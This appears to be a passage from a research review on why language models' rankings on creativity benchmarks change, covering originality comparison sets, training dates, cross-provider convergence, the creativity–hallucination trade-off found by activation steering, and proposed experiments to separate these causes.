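Metaphors about time show how much an originality score can depend on the set of answers used for comparison. Among the answers from 15 newer models, 16.4% compared time to a pickpocket. Among the answers from 43 older open-weight models, 4.5% compared it to a thief, which Schaeffer and colleagues treat as the same metaphor. If originality were 1 minus the share of answers that use an idea, this metaphor would score 0.84 against the first set and 0.96 against the second. The two groups of models received slightly different prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

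Changing the comparison set can also reverse the order of two models. In an invented example, model A always answers with one idea and model B with another.

| Comparison set | Share with A's idea | Share with B's idea | A's originality | B's originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by people | 5% | 20% | **0.95** | 0.80 |
| Answers by other models | 40% | 10% | 0.60 | **0.90** |

Model A's idea is rare among people but common among models, so A leads in the first row and trails in the second, even though each model gives the same answer in both rows.

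Novelty depends on the comparison set by definition, but it is less clear how much this explains the changes in rankings on real benchmarks. In CreativityPrism, the novelty measures agreed with one another less than the quality or diversity measures did, as expected if comparison sets affect rankings. But those measures also came from different tasks, so differences in the skills the tasks require could produce the same result.

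Training dates can have a similar effect. Among the 17 models in CreativityPrism, later releases tended to score higher. Hou and colleagues warn that later models may have an advantage on measures that reward departures from existing text or solutions, because their training data may include newer material.

This advantage would help newer models on some tasks and not on others, and probably more on the Creativity Index than on a test such as the DAT, which has no collection of earlier answers. The evidence is only correlational, and newer models are usually also more capable.

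### Models becoming more alike

Different companies' models also seem to be giving increasingly similar answers. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, August 2026) covers 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed unusual uses for ten objects and answered 100 open-ended prompts taken from real conversations, the same prompts that *Artificial Hivemind* used.

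Patel and colleagues sorted the 27 months in which models came out into nine consecutive groups. Within each group, they measured the embedding distance between answers to the same prompt by models from different providers. They then fitted a straight line to the distances:

distance = starting level + slope × group number

On unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first group to below 0.40 in the last, with a slope of −0.01385 per group. On the 100 open-ended prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, with a slope of −0.00167. Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time choosing one model at random from each provider in each group. Every slope was negative, so the trend does not depend on which model represents a provider.

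It is less clear whether the ideas have converged or only their presentation. For the unusual uses task, the team turned each model's whole list into a single vector. If newer models increasingly write lists of similar length with similar explanations, the distance between these vectors could fall while the ideas stay different. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to *Artificial Hivemind* applies here too, and a comparison with answers that express different ideas would help settle it. Each model also answered each prompt only once.

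Patel and colleagues describe the trend as an association with release date, not an effect of time. They say their analysis cannot account for links between providers through shared training data, similar training methods and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They also interpret the trend as a sign that models are becoming less creative, but the distances alone don't show this, because two models can produce the same ideas even when those ideas are rare among people.

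The study did not rank the models, so any effect on rankings is conjecture. If models' answers become more alike, their originality scores relative to one another should move closer together. Small differences and chance would then have more influence on the rankings. The effect would be larger on the unusual uses task, where the slope was about eight times as steep, than on the open-ended prompts.

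Convergence among models could also reduce the advantage of newer training data. A recent model might score higher on a measure that compares its text with an old web collection, but lower on one that compares its answers with those of other recent models.

### Invention and false facts

Some creative tasks reward invention, while others penalize anything untrue. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same parts of a model contribute to both creative writing and factual errors, using two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

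In the first experiment, researchers switched off small parts of each model one at a time by replacing each part's output with its average value. They selected the ten parts whose loss lowered scores most on the cue-word story task and CS4, then switched off those parts while the models answered factual questions. For several of the ten, this raised accuracy more than switching off almost any of 200 randomly chosen parts did.

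The second experiment used activation steering, one of the two methods compared in *CreativityNeuro*. It adjusted the model's internal signals using a "creativity direction", the average difference between those signals when the model wrote unconventional stories and when it wrote straightforward ones from the same words. Adding this direction pushed the model toward creative writing, and subtracting it pushed the model away.

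The table shows the results at the two extremes and without any adjustment. In the cue-word task, surprise measures how much a story shifts from one sentence to the next.

| | Away from creativity | No adjustment | Toward creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model: correct trivia answers | 54.2% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| First model: surprise | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| Second model: correct trivia answers | 50.0% | 45.0% | 33.8% |
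| Second model: surprise | 0.058 | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The creativity direction was also close to the direction that separated wrong trivia answers from right ones, with a cosine of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. The adjustment carried over to some other tasks. Pushing Llama toward creativity raised its score for unusual uses from 19.3 to 28.6 but barely changed its DAT score. Pushing Qwen raised its DAT score from 68.1 to 73.7.

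This is experimental evidence of a trade-off inside each model, and it suggests how the ranking of two models might reverse between tasks. Training that makes a model more careful with facts could help on KOMBINE's association task, where one false fact gives a score of zero, and hurt on the DAT, which has no facts to get wrong. But Glazer and colleagues did not compare rankings, and their two models are small and similar. Their measure of surprise also captures only one kind of creativity, and a poorly connected story can score well on it.

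When different models are compared, the more imaginative ones can also be more accurate. Tang and colleagues tested 79 models and found that nearly all the reliable links were between higher imagination scores and fewer unsupported inventions. Both results can be true, because pushing one model toward invention may make it less accurate, while a generally stronger model may be better at both than a weaker one.

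### Experiments that would separate the causes

Several of these causes could produce similar changes in rank. For example, a newer model might do worse on a variety benchmark because of its post-training, its capability or its similarity to other recent models. The table lists experiments that would help distinguish the causes.

| Proposed cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
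| Harder requirements | Use the same prompts with few and many requirements, and compare originality on the prompts that both models pass | The order by originality stays the same, but the overall order changes |
| Post-training | Tune copies of one base model, changing only the data or only the method | The copies change places between single answers and repeated ones |
| Training emphasis | Give copies of one model equal amounts of extra training on code, stories or divergent thinking | Each copy gains most on the task closest to its extra training |
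| Comparison set | Score one fixed collection of answers against web text, human answers and other models' answers | The order changes although the answers do not |
| Training dates | Use problems and reference texts that are newer than every model's training data | Newer models lose part of their lead |
| Convergence | Collect repeated answers from older models, newer models and people, and label the ideas | Newer models share more ideas, and the gaps between their originality scores shrink |
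| Invention and false facts | Push several models toward or away from creativity, then rank them on tasks with and without factual checks | The same model rises on one kind of task and falls on the other |

The comparison-set experiment is the easiest to run because it can reuse saved answers from an existing benchmark. The requirements experiment is also practical for commercial models, since it changes only the prompts. It has to use prompts that both models pass, because a weaker model's successes may come mostly from the easier prompts.

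The experiments on training need access to a model's parameters. Nakajima and colleagues call for such tests to find out why larger models gave more relevant but less novel words on the CDAT, and Karouzos and colleagues want researchers to vary the training data directly. For now, outside researchers can run these experiments only on open-weight models, which are usually small. The results might not carry over to the largest commercial models, but the developers of those models could run the same tests on unreleased versions.

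Researchers would learn more by varying several causes in one study than by testing each separately. For example, they could give four differently tuned copies of one model easy and hard versions of a task, and score every answer against two comparison sets. They could then estimate how much each cause changes the ranking, and whether post-training matters more when the task is hard.
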